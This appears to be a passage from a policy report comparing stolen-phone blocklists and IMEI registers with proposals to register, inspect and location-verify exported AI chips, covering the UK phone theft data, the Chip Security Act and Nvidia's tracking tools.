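In October 2025 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the Home Secretary asking why the companies had still not adopted cloud-based blocking or locks tied to the IMEI. In March 2026 the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave them until 1 June to make stolen phones unusable or face legislation, as Bennett reported. On 1 June the Met asked for an update and gave them five more working days, according to The National's *Tech giants given police deadline* (2026).

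The Met then announced an agreement with Apple under which the two share the identifiers of stolen phones and track whether they reappear, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. Apple had also strengthened its owner-controlled protections. TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* reports that iOS 26.4 turned on Stolen Device Protection by default, and that Apple had reportedly fixed a problem that let thieves reset phones with illicit software. These changes protect the owner's account and the phone's lock, but they do not require Apple to refuse every phone on the operators' blocklist.

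IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* reports that reactivations of snatched iPhones fell by around 60% and credits the data-sharing agreement. Sharing data cannot lock a phone, so Apple's software changes are a more plausible cause. Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (2026) reports only that a significant number of the phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated. This is still better evidence than the 2024 sample, because it distinguishes phones that work from phones that merely came online.

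Theft in London was already falling before the agreement.

| Period | Phone thefts and robberies in London | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,439 | – |
| 2025 | 71,867 | −12% |
| January to August 2025 | 49,136 | – |
| January to August 2026 | 39,793 | −19% |

These figures come from Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*, which credits police action. Other counts differ. The National gives 70,262 for 2024, perhaps because it leaves out robberies. Mobile News' *EE teams up with filmmakers to spotlight organised phone theft* says thieves took more than 100,000 phones in 2025 and that thefts were still rising.

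The Met says targeted policing halved thefts in the West End. Apple's changes may have contributed to the fall in 2026, but most of those eight months had passed before the agreement could have had much effect. Comparing iPhone thefts with thefts of other phones would be more informative, as it was when Apple introduced Activation Lock. It would also show whether thieves had switched to other makes.

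In July 2026, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking ministers about progress on phone theft, according to its *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026).

### Blocking phones that nobody stole

That summer, *Insecurity of Lost/Stolen Phone Reporting Services* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave some support to Apple's worry about false reports. The study examined how a theft report travels from the person who makes it to the carrier and then to other carriers. Lorditch (2026) describes the results in *Security flaws could block devices from cellular networks*, written for Michigan State University, where the study's lead researchers work. The researchers found six weaknesses and carried out two experimental attacks on working 4G and 5G networks to show that an outsider could get a legitimate device blocked.

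Three weaknesses allow false entries onto the blocklist. Some devices do not protect their IMEI well enough from outsiders. Some carriers accept reports about devices that have never been on the reporter's account. Carriers also share entries without enough security information for other carriers to recognise reports that are probably false.

These faults stem from a gap in the standards. Neither 3GPP nor the GSMA specifies how a carrier should check the identity of someone reporting a device, or what proves that the person owns it, so each carrier follows its own policy. The GSMA's registry rules specify an entry's format, including the reason code, but an operator that receives an entry from abroad has to trust that someone checked the facts.

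In the first demonstration, the researchers showed that an attacker could cut off a home security system's mobile connection. Many such systems use Wi-Fi and keep a mobile connection as a backup, so if the Wi-Fi also failed, an alarm might not reach the homeowner or the monitoring centre. Two American providers with more than 41% of the market between them used vulnerable modem chips. Electricity meters, industrial sensors and medical monitors use the same kind of modem, but the researchers did not demonstrate the attack on those.

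In the second demonstration, the researchers used a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold7 to show that an attacker could find out a phone's identifier before the model went on sale and have the phone blocked as lost or stolen. Because carriers share entries, one false report can spread across several networks. An attacker could also try to block large numbers of new phones at once, though the researchers did not test the attack on that scale.

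This kind of attack would do more damage if Apple and Google refused to activate any blocklisted phone, because the buyer of a new phone could not use it even on Wi-Fi. The narrower design Apple has considered would protect people already using their phones, but not these buyers.

The study showed what an attacker could do, which is consistent with Vodafone's report that it noticed no significant abuse. But a carrier that doesn't check ownership has few ways to notice a false report, other than a complaint from the person it has cut off. The absence of complaints is reassuring about the present, when an attacker gains little from a false report, but it is weaker evidence about a system in which one report could disable a phone worldwide.

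Chen and colleagues proposed four kinds of remedy:

- wider 3GPP testing of how well devices protect their IMEI
- stronger checks on the identity of people who report a loss
- several independent pieces of evidence linking the reporter to the device
- stricter security requirements for the GSMA's shared register

Requiring evidence that the phone belongs to the reporter would probably do the most to prevent false reports, because a purchase record or months of use on the reporter's account is harder to fake. Keeping the IMEI secret offers limited protection, since it appears on the box and in dealers' records. Checking the reporter's identity would deter some attackers, but a person can give their real name and still report somebody else's phone.

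Any extra check also slows down honest victims, as India's one-day wait for a passcode already does. Guan-Hua Tu, one of the researchers, told Lorditch that the aim was to make attacks harder without making reporting difficult for people who had really lost a phone. The GSMA acknowledged the findings and passed them to its device security group.

### False claims by owners

Owners also make false reports. Some claim insurance for a phone they still have, for example to avoid paying for an upgrade. The GSMA says that such claims, along with theft reports for phones that were only lost, kept operators' figures from giving any real insight into theft. It does not estimate how common they are.

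Blocking makes this fraud less attractive because the claimant can no longer use the phone on a local network, but they can still sell it abroad or for parts. A local buyer who does not check the blocklist may pay for a phone that the seller then reports stolen.

Some operators and insurers require the owner to file a crime report first. That probably deters people who would lie to a phone company but not to the police, but it does not establish that a theft took place. The MP who tracked his phone to Algeria told the hearing that the police gave him a crime number and left him to sort it out himself. If officers cannot investigate a phone with a known location, they are unlikely to check whether a less documented theft happened.

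Farrell suggested that insurers offer lower premiums to customers who register their IMEI in advance. He meant this to encourage reporting, but it would also help prove ownership, because an IMEI the insurer recorded before the theft is much better evidence than one the customer supplies afterwards.

### Proving ownership and lifting a block

Companies that finance phones have largely solved the problem of proving ownership. Trustonic works for more than 70 operators, retailers and lenders in 35 countries. They send it their phones' IMEIs before sale, so it knows which company may order a lock on each phone. Price told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that one Mexican customer had been losing 35% of its financed phones to theft, fraud and missed payments, and that Trustonic cut this to under 1% in 18 months. He was selling the system and did not say how much of the improvement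 came from less theft rather than from borrowers paying on time.

Price wanted the UK to build a national version by collecting the IMEI of every imported phone. He conceded that it would not cover phones already in use. It would also identify owners with less certainty than Trustonic's own service, because an import record shows which company brought a phone into the country, not who bought it from a shop or received it as a gift.

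The police have another reason to want better links between phones and owners. When officers find a phone on a suspect, they often cannot read its IMEI because the phone is locked, so they cannot trace the victim. Conway asked the manufacturers to display the number on locked phones. Farrell had gone further in 2015, proposing a visible number on the outside of every handset, like a licence plate, so that buyers and police could check it. Either change would make stolen phones easier to identify, but it would also give more people the number they need to make a false report, so carriers would have to start checking ownership first.

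Much less is known about what happens to an owner whose phone is wrongly blocked. The committee heard only one account of an appeal, which was Vodafone's assurance that it can undo a mistake. Nobody explained what evidence the owner would need, how long a reversal would take or how many people had asked for one. Colombia at least publishes a list of acceptable proof.

Appeals are even harder across borders. Suppose a carrier in one country accepts a false report about a phone that belongs to another carrier's customer abroad. The customer's own carrier can stop applying the block on its network, but it cannot delete the other carrier's entry from the shared registry. The customer would have to persuade a foreign company that has no contract with them and has already accepted someone else's claim to own the phone. The owner of a blocked alarm system may not know that it has an IMEI, and might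 discover the problem only when the Wi-Fi fails.

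## 2023 to 2026: proposals to register AI chips

The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips, but it has no reliable record of where the exported ones are. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Customers install them by the thousand in data centres. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China. The US government later extended the requirement to other countries, partly to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

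The export limits have changed several times. In early 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for certain advanced chips individually instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. President Trump had announced that the government would take a 25% fee on the sales. Nvidia could now seek to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Newsday. An H200 in Shanghai can therefore be legal or smuggled, depending on who bought it, so a registry would have to record each chip's owner as well as its location.

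### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into the country that year, or plausibly a few thousand. It put the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still described the exact volume as unknown.

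Press reports give a better idea of the size of individual deals. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million or about $37,500 each, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. The New York Times found a market vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth over $100 million.

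*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a much larger alleged diversion, in which the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. A registry of Nvidia's exports would not have caught this, because the deception took place when the front companies ordered the chips from TSMC.

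### A registry with random inspections

CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, start a pilot registry of exported AI chips. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of a licence that BIS would normally grant. The registry would list each chip's identifier and owner, and owners would have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip.

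Every two weeks BIS would pick chips at random and tell their owners to post them to one of about 30 American trade offices around the world. Staff would scan the identifier, look for tampering and check the parcel's receipts to see where it came from, then return the chip within a day or two. CNAS wanted a deadline too short for someone to bring a chip back from China or Russia unnoticed.

If the chip did not arrive or failed the inspection, BIS could investigate the owner and any previous owners, visit the owner's premises, or issue a temporary order barring the owner from buying more controlled chips. None of these measures would stop a missing chip from working.

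The programme could be small because CNAS wanted to catch large-scale smuggling, not every missing chip. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 chips from a stock of 1 million. Each random draw then has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is where it should be. The chance that *n* draws all miss the smuggled chips is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and BIS wants that chance to be no more than 10%:

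n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 229

Checking every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. If the stock grew to 10 million chips, finding the same 10,000 would take roughly ten times as many inspections. CNAS estimated the cost at about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. The two figures are close because most of the money would go on staffing the offices. A pilot using existing BIS inspectors could cost less than $1 million.

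If smugglers were taking about 140,000 chips from a stock of 10 million, about 160 random inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. This assumes that the smuggled chips are in the registry. Inspectors could not select a chip that someone exported before the registry began and never registered.

The formula also assumes that owners have no plausible excuse for a missing chip. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100s, then the most common controlled chip, fail each year in intensive use. It used this figure to show that inspections would barely disturb data centres, which already swap out far more chips for repair. But 5% of a million chips is 50,000 a year, so a smuggler could report 10,000 chips as broken without standing out much. BIS would need to see the failed chips, or at least a random sample of them.

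*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that producers and resellers report transfers of chips, which would give investigators a chain of owners. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, they could start with the last company recorded as having it. That company might be innocent, since a thief or a dishonest haulier could have taken the chip, but it would have to explain why it had not reported the loss.

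Concerned about what happens to responsibility as chips change hands, CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip should be and check that it is there, even after repeated resales. The body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. A smuggler could still give that body a false address, but the check would no longer depend on the smuggler's own report.

### What identifies a GPU

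A data-centre GPU has three kinds of identity, and they differ greatly in how easily a smuggler can falsify them.

| Identity | Where it is | What a smuggler can do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | On a label on the board, and often on the server and packaging | Peel off the label and print another |
| Number readable by software | In memory on the board, where management software can read it | Alter the memory, or make the server's software report a different number |
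| Secret key | Inside the processor, from the factory | Keep the chip offline, or try to extract the key from the silicon |

The serial number printed on an Nvidia data-centre board should match the one that Nvidia's management software displays. An inspector who compares the two can catch a smuggler who changed only the label. The comparison is less useful if the smuggler also controls the server, because the smuggler could make it display a false number.

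The secret key allows a stronger check, called attestation, which works like the signature test that ITU described for phones. Nvidia has put a unique private key in each data-centre GPU since at least the H100 generation, and it issues a certificate for the matching public key, so printing a new label on a chip does not change the identity that the key proves. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware along with the random number, so the checker also learns what firmware the chip is running.

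Attestation does little to help a customs officer with a sealed box, however, because a chip has to be running before it can sign anything. Smugglers have concentrated on disguising shipments. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. According to court documents, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and hide their destination.

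In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers obtained GPUs by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand, and that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with ones bearing the name of a nonexistent company, Sandkyan. If the allegations are true, the smugglers changed everything a person could read on the outside and did not need to alter the electronics.

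The false statements may also come from people in the chip trade. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Server makers are among the companies that would report transfers to a registry, and someone able to arrange a diversion might also be able to arrange a false report.

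Investigators can already track some chips without the chip trade's cooperation. US authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. A tracker can help build a case against a particular suspect, but it covers only shipments already under investigation.

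### Timing a chip's reply

Inspectors can visit only a small share of chips, so several researchers have proposed verifying chips' approximate locations by timing messages sent over the internet. GPS does not work well for this, because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each one has to go out and return, so:

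greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company in Singapore has registered a GPU there. If a landmark in the city gets a valid reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The key and the timing are both necessary. Without the key, the smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in Hong Kong. Because only the GPU holds the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to Hong Kong and wait for the signature, which would lengthen the delay. A smuggler who managed to extract the key could put it in the Singapore computer and pass the test.

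A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a GPU that takes 30 milliseconds to answer may be in Hong Kong or in Singapore behind a congested connection. The test can prove that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it has moved away. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, made a similar point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

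The method is also accurate only to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not one Singapore data centre from another, or from one just across the border in Malaysia. A chip can pass every location check if a forbidden buyer uses it in a permitted city.

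Such a system would record each chip's expected location and the results of its checks. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A failed check would give inspectors a lead. CSET prefers this combination of timing checks and physical inspections to mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software, based on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

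The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued that a software-only version of location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and suggested combining it with a central registry. CSET later called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that engineers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100s. A demonstration with a cooperating owner does not test how well the method works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

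CSET concluded that location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that its serious shortcomings had received too little attention. It therefore advised regulators to let each company choose its own method at first, and to mandate a specific method only after testing.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsors the House version. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to check whether they have gone to a forbidden destination.

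The bill has since become less strict and would take effect more slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first version with the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It is a blog post, and Rehman supports the bill and says she has no legal background.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
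| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If Congress passed the March text in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until about the end of 2030. The first requirement would apply to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a GPU already abroad would seem to be exempt until its owner next sold or moved it.

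The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The options include timed pings, company attestations and on-site audits, so the government could comply without having any chip report its location. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than surprise audits, so a smuggler would have time to borrow or move chips before the inspectors arrived.

Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. This wording suits the timing method, which can leave a chip's location unconfirmed without proving that it has moved. It could also produce many reports about slow networks and broken servers, so how BIS sorted the reports would matter as much as the mechanism.

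According to Rehman, section 6(c) of the bill permits Commerce to keep a registry of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it, but does not require it to.

The bill had broad support in committee. Huizenga's office reported a unanimous 42–0 vote (Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*), while Bloomberg Government described a voice vote. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backed the bill, noted that the committee text also excluded chips exported for purposes other than AI and required a yearly comparison of American chips with foreign rivals. A version dated 28 June, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), kept the one-year deadline for the first mechanisms.

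In July, lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

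Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. As of 5 December 2026, none of the three is law.

### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia instead of smuggling one. Location checks would not detect this, because the chip stays where its owner registered it. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed the problem in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

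The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. An H100 scores just under 16,000 on the performance scale in the export rules. If the threshold uses the same scale, it equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than the thousands that CNAS said a laboratory needed to train a leading model in 2023. But a laboratory could rent fewer chips from each of several data centres, so BIS would need to add up rentals across providers.

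The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any Chinese owners behind them. These investigations need records of who is using a chip, which none of the registry proposals would collect. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks for similar records, requiring neoclouds (newer firms that rent out GPU capacity) to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

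The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says that companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS could use these licences and reports to start the kind of registry CNAS proposed, at least for new shipments to those five countries.

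### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking

Nvidia has publicly objected mainly to kill switches. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. A faulty switch could also shut down data centres whose owners had done nothing wrong.

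The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the clause it quotes only says that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That stops Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it does not ban a company from building one. The supporters are right on the main point, because a chip can sign a reply to a ping without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

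The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

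Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Resellers worry about delay. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that supplies GPU servers in Malaysia, complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that he would gladly adopt tracking software if it helped those customers get approval.

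The software he meant is Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. It monitors the health of a customer's GPUs, shows where they are and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, so it resembles the method the bill's supporters want.

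On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that customers could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said that it would continue to inspect customers' sites and that it supported a law to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

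The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress on how the company's chips had reached China. At a Senate hearing that week, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing the chips. Senator Jim Banks, the main sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against an earlier export bill.

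Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while factories make millions of AI chips a year. The new requirement will raise that number, but it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, and Nvidia has given no start date. Smugglers who get GPUs by claiming the chips are for American customers, as prosecutors allege in the Sandkyan case, would not have to install Fleet Intelligence.

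## Which lessons from phone registers carry over to AI chips

Several authors have compared AI chips with phones. They disagree partly because some are thinking of the IMEI blocklist, others of the owner's activation lock, and others of the protected hardware inside the handset.

IAPS makes the most direct comparison with phone registers. It presents the blocklist as a familiar example of remote attestation, in which a device proves its state to someone elsewhere, and notes that the handset encrypts the IMEI it sends to the network. The blocklist is a fair example of a remote check that works on a huge scale, but phones don't provide the proof that attestation requires. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the IMEI on its way to the network, but doesn't show that the IMEI is true.

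CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) draws instead on the iPhone's hardware, which prevents people from installing unauthorised apps. It argues that similar mechanisms could enforce export rules on AI chips, and that leading firms already sell much of the technology. It concedes that firms do not usually design the commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Hardening them would take the leading firms 18 months to four years.

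Supporters of location checks have pointed out that iPhones already have a similar function and that owners can remotely disable a stolen one, AI Frontiers reports. Nvidia rejected the comparison in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that it "doesn't hold water" because "find my phone" and remote wiping are optional software features that the user controls.

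Nvidia is right that the owner controls a phone's activation lock. That lock protects the owner from thieves, but a lock on an exported chip would restrain the owner. If chips used the same kind of lock as phones, a smuggler who bought them would have the password.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that location software under the owner's control would not be a backdoor by Nvidia's own definition. This answers the security objection well, but it creates a problem for enforcement, because an owner who controls the software can switch it off. Regulators would have to treat missing location reports as a reason to investigate.

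### The two kinds of register side by side

Nobody appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of phone registers and chip registries, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the evidence about each.

| Feature | Phones | AI chips | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A phone states a number | A chip with a protected key can prove its identity | Favours chips |
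| Checkpoint | Normal service requires a mobile network | A chip can compute with no outside connection | Fails |
| Reporting | Theft victims want to report | Holders of diverted chips want to hide them | Fails for theft, holds for untaxed phones |
| Makers and scale | Billions of devices, many makers | Millions of devices, few makers | Favours chips |
| Value | Hundreds of dollars each | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Mixed |
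| Repair | Repairers had tools to rewrite the number | A new processor brings a new key | Favours chips |
| Devices already sold | Networks can list the phones in use | No network sees all the chips in use | Holds, and is harder for chips |
| Uncooperative countries | Most foreign operators do not take part | China has reasons to resist | Mixed |
| Wrongful blocking | One owner loses service | A data centre could stop work | Holds, with higher stakes |
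| Remote use | The network sees the handset and the SIM | The registry sees the owner but not the renter | Fails |

### Identity

Phone registers were weak from the start because a handset reports its IMEI without proving that the number is its own. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign a challenge with a secret key, so a chip registry could use from the start a test that the ITU was still only describing for phones in 2020. The registry would lose that advantage if it recorded only printed serial numbers.

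*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit body to keep a register of AI chips, argues that a good identifier should be hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. It suggests a key like the one in the Secure Enclave, the protected part of Apple's processors. A separate security chip costs less than a dollar, but someone could swap it, so the key has to be on the same piece of silicon as the AI processor. The phone industry had the same worry in 2004, when its design principles called for manufacturers to stop people from replacing memory chips.

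In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a design for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. He notes that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection. Tampering was much harder to detect on phones, since someone could rewrite an IMEI through software and leave the handset looking the same.

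*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports little evidence on how well physical tamper-proofing works in practice. Sealing an AI chip in a protective enclosure is also difficult, because the chip needs powerful cooling and fast connections to neighbouring chips, and both must pass through the enclosure.

Even so, breaking one chip's key should give an attacker only one false identity, whereas a single box of the kind criminals sold in the 2000s could change the IMEIs of many phones. This is an inference from how the keys work, and it assumes that attackers don't find a flaw shared by every chip of a model.

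### The missing checkpoint

A phone has to connect to an operator for ordinary service, and the operator can check its IMEI each time it connects. An AI chip can run in a building where nobody checks its identity. Giving the chip a more secure identity, such as a cryptographic key, does not solve this, because the key can identify the chip only when someone sends it a challenge. The closest equivalent is a blocked phone that still works on Wi-Fi, but a smuggled GPU can do all its work unchecked, permanently.

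The Chip Security Act accepts on-site audits for data centres with no outside connection. These audits are a reasonable substitute when the owner is honest, but a smuggler would not show auditors the building where the chips are kept.

One proposal would put the check inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that are cryptographic keys, each unlocking a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence.

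Suppose a licence covers 30 days of full use and smugglers deliver the chip to a forbidden buyer on day 10. The buyer gets 20 days of full use and then needs a new licence, which the provider can refuse. If the hardware resisted tampering, this would be a stronger check than phones have, since keeping the chip offline would not avoid it. It would also give the licence provider the power to stop chips, which Nvidia objects to.

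Inspectors could also look for the data centres that house the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that AI chips use a lot of power and give off heat that aircraft and satellites can detect. An unexplained hot site would give inspectors a reason to visit. But a data centre full of smuggled GPUs looks much like one full of legal GPUs, and China has many legal ones.

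### Victims and unwilling holders

According to GSMA, phones are typically on the Block List because someone reported them lost or stolen. In an ordinary chip diversion, nobody has a loss to report, because the seller and broker have been paid and the buyer has the chips. A blocklist that depended on such reports would therefore include GPUs stolen from warehouses and lorries, but almost none of the diverted ones.

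Untaxed phones are a closer precedent for AI chips than stolen phones, because the owner of an untaxed phone, like the holder of an illicit chip, will not report it. A chip registry would therefore have to start from a list of permitted devices, as Pakistan and Nigeria did. Those governments can find unlisted phones because mobile networks detect every phone that connects. AI chips have no equivalent network, so a registry's operators could discover that a registered chip was missing but would struggle to find one that was never registered. This is the main reason to expect a chip registry to have worse coverage than a phone register, even if its individual records are better.

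To get information from people who would rather not give it, *OHGOOD* suggests making the buyer confirm each transfer. Otherwise, a seller could claim to have passed on chips that it still held. Presumably, this also gives an honest seller a reason to report the transfer, since confirmation ends its responsibility for the chip. Confirmation does not help if the buyer is a shell company working with the smugglers, although the proposal would also require companies to name their real owners.

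The second is a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, which the register would return to the current owner in five annual instalments. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year, which would not deter a smuggler who could charge a forbidden buyer an extra $10,000. The deposit is more useful for detecting smuggling, because an unclaimed instalment points investigators to the last known owner. For that to work, the register would have to require fresh proof of possession with each claim, because a smuggler who only had to submit a form could collect the instalments too.

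### Few makers and expensive chips

The GSMA holds data on more than 8 billion devices, according to its *Services Showcase* (2023). Even if the number of controlled chips reached 10 million, the figure CNAS used for its larger inspection programme, the GSMA's data would cover more than 800 times as many devices.

AI chips also come from far fewer companies than phones do. In a 2024 analysis of a possible American registry, the research group Convergence Analysis put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the high-end market at over 95%. Most other designers rent out access to their chips instead of selling them. The government could therefore register nearly all new chips on sale by working with two or three firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres.

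The concentration of chip manufacturing removes one of the worst problems of phone registers, which is counterfeit devices. Pakistan found more than 24 million fake or replica devices in two years, because a small workshop can assemble a phone and give it any number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it would be very hard to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the leading edge. Smugglers therefore have to obtain real chips that came from a legitimate factory. The manufacturer can still be wrong about who its customer is, as TSMC allegedly was about Huawei's front companies.

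Cheating is more worthwhile with AI chips than with phones because chips are worth far more. A stolen phone sells for £300 to £400 on the street in London, while CNAS priced a controlled chip at $40,000. An attack costing $5,000 per device would lose money on a phone but could be profitable on a GPU. A reseller who bought the chip honestly gains only the premium a prohibited buyer will pay, but a laboratory that cannot buy chips legally may value access at more than the list price.

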